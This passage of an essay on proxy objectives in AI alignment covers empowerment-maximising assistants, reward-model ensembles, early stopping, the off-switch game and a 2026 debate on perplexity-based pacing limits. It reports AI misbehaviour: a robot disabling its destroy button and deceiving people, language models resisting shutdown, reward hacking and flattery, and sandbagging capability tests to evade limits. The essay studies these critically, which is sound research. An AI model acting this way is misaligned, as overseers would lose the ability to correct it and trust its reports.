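Heitzig and Potham reply that their robot will eventually obey irreversible orders, because a goal that a person can never reach adds nothing to that person's power. It may ask for confirmation first. In one of their examples, the user gives the wrong order 10% of the time and loses 1% of a goal's worth for each step of delay. Each goal has a value of 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks once. Asking a second time lowers the value very slightly. But the robot will ask more often if it also values people's later power, because they keep the option until it acts. It could therefore delay a good deal before obeying.

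### Taking power from a bystander

Helping one person may reduce what others can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this on random 5 × 5 grids containing a user, a bystander, walls and movable boxes. They trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help achieve it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

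| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout the assistant harmed the bystander directly by pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal, where it couldn't pull them back, and then standing on the goal itself. In another it only failed to help. The bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box. This counts as disempowerment in the comparison because an assistant moving boxes at random might have freed the bystander by accident.

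Guessing the user's goal did much worse than empowerment when the assistant was powerful, which defenders of empowerment can cite in its favour. Yang and colleagues suggest that empowerment's figure was as low as 27% because the assistant calculated the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it had little reason to freeze the bystander. A more accurate forecast might have given it a reason, since its goal included no concern for the bystander.

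Heitzig and Potham address this by including everyone's power in the objective. Yang and colleagues tried a simple version that added the bystander's empowerment to the user's. This joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals under it. Nobody has yet tested whether Heitzig and Potham's penalty for inequality would produce a better compromise.

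### Whose power, and power to do what?

When an AI system serves several people, the goal "maximise human power" doesn't specify how to divide its help among them. Sen showed that utilitarians face a similar difficulty. If a disabled person gets half as much utility as someone else from any income, a utilitarian dividing a fixed sum between them will give more to the other person, who was already better off. The same problem arises with power. Suppose an assistant has 120 hours to divide between Tom, who gains one option from each hour of help, and Maya, who is disabled and gains one from every two hours. If it maximises their total number of options, it will give all 120 hours to Tom.

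| What the assistant maximises | Hours for Maya | Hours for Tom | Maya's options | Tom's options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of options | 0 | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Total bits | 60 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Heitzig and Potham's score, ξ = 1 | 70 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| The same score, ξ = 10 | 78 | 42 | 39 | 42 |

Each row maximises human power in some sense, and the designer has to choose between them. This is the dispute about the mix again, with power in place of welfare. Heitzig and Potham (2026) state the axioms behind each formula and call the remaining numbers normative parameters, so a critic can see what they have assumed and argue for a different ξ. This answers the charge of smuggling, but they also concede that somebody has to decide how much inequality to accept, which a neutral means was supposed to avoid.

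The choice of goals is more troubling, because Heitzig and Potham count every possible goal equally. Under their formula, any independent choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit. A choice between two ringtones therefore adds as much power as the choice of whether to see one's children. If an assistant took away the choice about the children and added two such choices between ringtones, the person's power would increase by this measure. Counting goals equally still assigns them weights, and hardly anyone would accept these weights.

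Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the AI system gradually learns which goals people are likely to have and gives those more weight. This requires some guessing again, but the guesses are easier. An assistant can be confident that most parents care more about their children than about ringtones without knowing what any particular parent wants today. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) goes further, holding that assistance should enable projects that contribute to a person's real freedom or well-being, since help that doesn't may be paternalistic. Heitzig and Potham object that such approaches require a much deeper understanding of what people's freedoms mean and a list of basic capabilities that is hard to draw up.

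They also admit that their robot might sometimes deceive people about how others will behave, if false beliefs helped everyone to coordinate. In most versions of one example, the robot lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because people would lose its help for good. They say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot does these things only when they increase total human power by the measure. But that uses the measure to judge itself, when it should be judged by the ends it is meant to serve. People would most need the destroy button if the robot had misjudged what gives them power, and in that case its calculation that they are better off without the button would be wrong too.

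## Choosing an objective when only proxies are available

Anyone who asks an AI system to increase human power has to write down a formula for power, and any formula can leave something out. Neth thinks everyone who tries to maximise anything faces a version of this problem. A hospital, for example, needs an objective that is both right and usable. A broad objective would cover everything that matters, including recovery, pain, dignity, how fairly the hospital treats people who are waiting, and the right trade-offs between them, but nobody can write all that down. A narrow objective, such as a shorter waiting list, is easy to write down but subject to proxy failure.

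The hospital could instead make consistent choices without writing down an objective. Decision theorists have proved that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, they choose as if they were maximising some function. One such condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Neth replies that consistency doesn't limit what the function contains. For example, a department that always prefers more papers, whatever they are worth, has consistent preferences.

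The other remedies accept that the objective will be a proxy and try to limit the damage.

### Minimum levels for other goods

The simplest remedy is to maximise the proxy but set a minimum for something else. In the example with happiness and beauty, people who maximise happiness alone end with no beauty and a total value of 4.25. If they have to keep at least 2 units of beauty, that takes 4 of the 20 units of resources. The other 16 produce 4 units of happiness, so the total is 6.0.

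The minimum doesn't have to be very accurate. Any minimum between 2 and 4 units gives a total of at least 6, and the best possible total is 6.64. But the resources can't meet a minimum above about 4.25.

To set a minimum for beauty, people must measure it well enough to tell whether they have 2 units of it, which is easier than deciding how much each unit is worth. A minimum doesn't help with goods that nobody thought to protect, which will still fall as low as they can. It can also become a proxy itself. Nursing homes under private equity, for example, added hours for the registered nurses whom regulators watch and cut the hours of frontline staff.

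Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version, in which a robot has to leave every uncounted good exactly as it is. Any increase in the proxy is then a real improvement, provided the proxy values the counted goods correctly. But the restriction also rules out good trades. People who start with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, and are using all their resources, can gain happiness only by giving up some beauty. The restriction forbids that trade, even though it would raise the total from 6 to 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also admit that it is hard to make a robot leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed.

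### Several proxies at once

Another approach is to use several proxies and require a good result on all of them. Suppose three separately trained reward models score a sound answer 7, 6 and 7, and a strange one 10, 9 and 2. The strange answer has the higher average, 7.0 against 6.7. If the developers go by the lowest score instead, the sound answer ranks higher, with 6 against 2. The disagreement over the strange answer suggests that at least one reward model scored it wrongly.

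Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this on small language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Like Gao and colleagues, they used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. They trained several reward models on the same data from different random starting points, then optimised either the lowest score or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. When they generated many answers and picked the one that scored best, this almost eliminated the decline in quality from too much optimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, it reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented the decline.

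Later in 2023, however, *Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that using a group of reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, because all the models sometimes make similar errors. Groups whose models differed from the earliest stage of training did better than groups whose models differed only in the last stage. By 2025 OpenAI was combining several reward signals to train ChatGPT, but it still released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

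The same approach applies outside AI. Neth suggests that several indicators may guide a government better than national income alone, although they can still miss whatever nobody measures. Taking the lowest of several scores would also answer Jensen's objection that a manager with several goals has none, because it produces a single number. But combining indicators still requires value judgements. Adding them requires weights, which people will dispute as they disputed the distributional weights for regulations. Taking the lowest requires someone to decide what level of health is as bad as a given level of schooling.

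### Stopping early

Many proxies are useful up to a point, but people can't find that point from the proxy alone.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues give a rule for this in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They treat the proxy and the true goal as two directions in space, and assume that the designer knows the largest possible angle between them. A change is certain to help if its own direction is close enough to the proxy's:

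angle between the change and the proxy < 90° − largest angle between the proxy and the true goal.

In the example, happiness points along one axis and true value points halfway between the two axes, so the angle between them is 45°. People who start with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty at first give up a quarter of a unit of beauty for each unit of happiness they gain. The direction of that change is about 14° from the happiness axis, well under the limit of 45°. The trade gets worse as they continue, and the angle reaches 45° when they have 3.32 units of each. This is the best possible state, and under the rule they stop there.

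If they know only that the angle between the proxy and the true goal is at most 60°, they have to stop once the trade reaches 30°, with a total of 6.54, slightly less than the best. In general, the less the designer knows about the true goal, the more improvement they give up by following the rule. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, where they could calculate everything exactly, but nobody knows the angle between a publication count and good research.

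Neth's version, which he calls "chill optimization", requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse. They build the best proxy they can, optimize it until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This doesn't guarantee that they reach the best state or even end up better off, because the first round of optimization may already do harm. But the harm won't keep growing once they notice it.

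How well this works depends on how soon people notice that the proxy is failing. People who start with 3 units of each good lose all their gains if they don't notice until a whole unit of beauty is gone. A school that drills pupils for tests may not learn for years whether they can do anything else. It may also be unclear whether the proxy is to blame. Neth adds that laws or institutions may keep people pursuing a target after they know it is failing.

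### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A proxy usually seems reasonable because it has agreed with the true goal in the situations people have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. It measures the correlation between the proxy and the true goal when an AI system follows a reference policy, meaning a way of behaving that already works tolerably well. Reward hacking is then defined as optimising a correlated proxy in a way that makes the system do worse on the true goal than the reference policy does.

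Their analysis leads to a guarantee about the true goal. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy,

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √D.

Here r is the correlation, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new behaviour has moved from the old. Suppose r is 0.8 and two new policies each raise the proxy by 1. The first has a √D of 1.1, so its true gain is at least 0.8 − 0.66 = 0.14. The second has a √D of 3, so the formula guarantees only that its true loss is no more than 1. Both policies have the same proxy score, but the second gets its score in situations where nobody has checked the proxy.

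Chatbot developers already penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, usually measured by the KL divergence. The chi-squared divergence rises much more when rare behaviour becomes common. If a model goes from doing something once in 1,000 times to once in 10, the KL divergence is about 0.37, while the chi-squared divergence is about 9.8. Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations a system gets into, not just its choices in each one. A car that steers one degree further to the left at every moment makes almost the same choices as before, but it will soon be off the road.

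In tests on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and on training a chatbot, the method prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in all four settings.

The guarantee depends on how good the reference policy is. If a hospital has always ignored patients' pain, staying close to its usual practice will preserve that fault. The method also makes it harder to get a system to do something new, because an excellent new treatment is as unfamiliar as a harmful one.

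### Changing the proxy along the way

In practice people often revise their targets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this by letting a person give the robot a new proxy at regular intervals, or switch the robot off.

Without further assumptions, the person should switch the robot off immediately, because in the worst case it could destroy a huge amount of an uncounted good for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot reduces an uncounted good only to put the resources into a counted one. They then prove that the proxy should count the goods with the highest sensitivity, meaning those that add the most value per unit of resources. Raising this proxy improves things as long as the world stays close to its starting state, so the robot must not change the world faster than people can respond.

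Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a stronger result by combining this with the rule against touching uncounted goods. At each step the proxy counts only the most sensitive good and the least sensitive one, and the robot holds everything else constant. Suppose there are three equally valuable goods, as hard to increase as happiness and beauty, and people have 2, 3 and 4 units of them, for a total of 9. The first good is the easiest to increase and the third is the hardest, so the robot trades the third for the first until there are 3.32 units of each. The total is now 9.64. The second good is now the easiest to increase, and trading one of the others for it brings the total to 9.66, within 0.01 of the best possible. They prove that the process eventually reaches the best state.

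Neth objects that this remedy needs measurements that people lack, which is why they used a proxy in the first place. Any good might have to enter the proxy at some stage, so people must be able to measure all of them. To find the sensitivities, they must know how much each good adds to true value. The robot has to hold the uncounted goods constant, which is hard if nobody can measure them. Neth also rejects the compactness condition, which the proof relies on.

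These objections seem decisive against using the theorem in practice, but people can revise a proxy sensibly with much less information. Neth gives the example of tests of machine intelligence. When a computer passes one, sceptics often say that the test didn't measure intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks it is right to replace the test if it was only ever a proxy and people have learned how a machine can pass it without general intelligence.

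### Leaving the objective open to correction

People who can't say in advance what they will want can instead agree on who will decide later. Contracts often work this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that economists have long regarded contracts as incomplete, because the parties make mistakes, can't enforce every term, or would find it too expensive to think of everything. According to an influential theory that Oliver Hart helped to develop, ownership matters because the owner of an asset, such as a machine, decides how to use it in any situation the contract doesn't cover.

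Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply the comparison to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, though the contract doesn't mention vases. Shared customs and the courts fill in the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term, so somebody has to build one in or be able to stop the robot.

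*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, explains why a robot might let its owner switch it off. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner stops the plan only if it is bad, the average is 6. A robot whose goal is to give its owner what the owner wants therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone.

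The robot has less reason to defer if the owner makes mistakes. In this example, it does no better by deferring once the owner is wrong 40% of the time, and a robot that is already sure its plan is good gains nothing from asking. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth adds that a robot may not value learning what people want, or may doubt that their response will reveal it. There is some evidence of language models resisting shutdown, though Neth notes that it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks that making AI systems accept being switched off is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

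People can correct a proxy, for example by stopping early or changing the objective, only if the system pursuing it can't prevent them.

### A speed limit for AI

AI developers are now arguing about a proxy for the capability of their own systems. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (November 2026), calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which is a measure of how well a model predicts text.

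A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. If p is always 40%, the loss is 0.92, and if p is always 50%, it is 0.69. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and before reinforcement learning.

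Pachocki argues that most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. In a passage that David Manheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, and says he doesn't know what they will be. A test for a particular skill can't cover skills nobody has thought of, so a general measure has an advantage here. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

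This is urgent because pretraining loss has begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, publishes Anthropic's own figures and offers to work on shared measures. But he sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

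First, loss does not capture what models learn in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan uses. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that summarises general capability.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
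| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI during that time.

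Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A developer facing a limit wants a bad score, which reverses the usual kind of gaming. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

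The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make AI more dangerous. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted the same shift of effort for teachers. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

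Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable a model is when its training ends, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and check the figures.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki also asked for other measurements, and according to Larsen and colleagues, his post lists advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among the problems. Manheim explains that comparison is difficult partly because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 120 on a passage, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.2 per token, and the one that divides it into 150 has a loss of 0.8. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference.

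The main disagreement is over how much a limit would achieve if reinforcement learning continued. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimates this from models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially once reinforcement learning is one of the few ways left to improve a model.

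Larsen and colleagues support the limit because halving the speed would still be a large effect, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI. They expect people to notice obvious gaming and improve the rule. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended or someone broke it.

Faisal reports Kaplan's view that a low loss implies at least a certain level of capability, while a high loss doesn't rule out greater capability. If so, loss is better as one of several triggers than as the only one. Suppose developers had to stop when the loss fell below 0.89 or the capability score passed 140. This rule would have stopped o1 and o3 because of their scores and GPT-4.5 because of its loss, and allowed only GPT-4o. A developer would have to disguise both figures to get around it. But a model can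 also deliberately do badly on capability tests, so auditors need to check the capability score as much as the loss.
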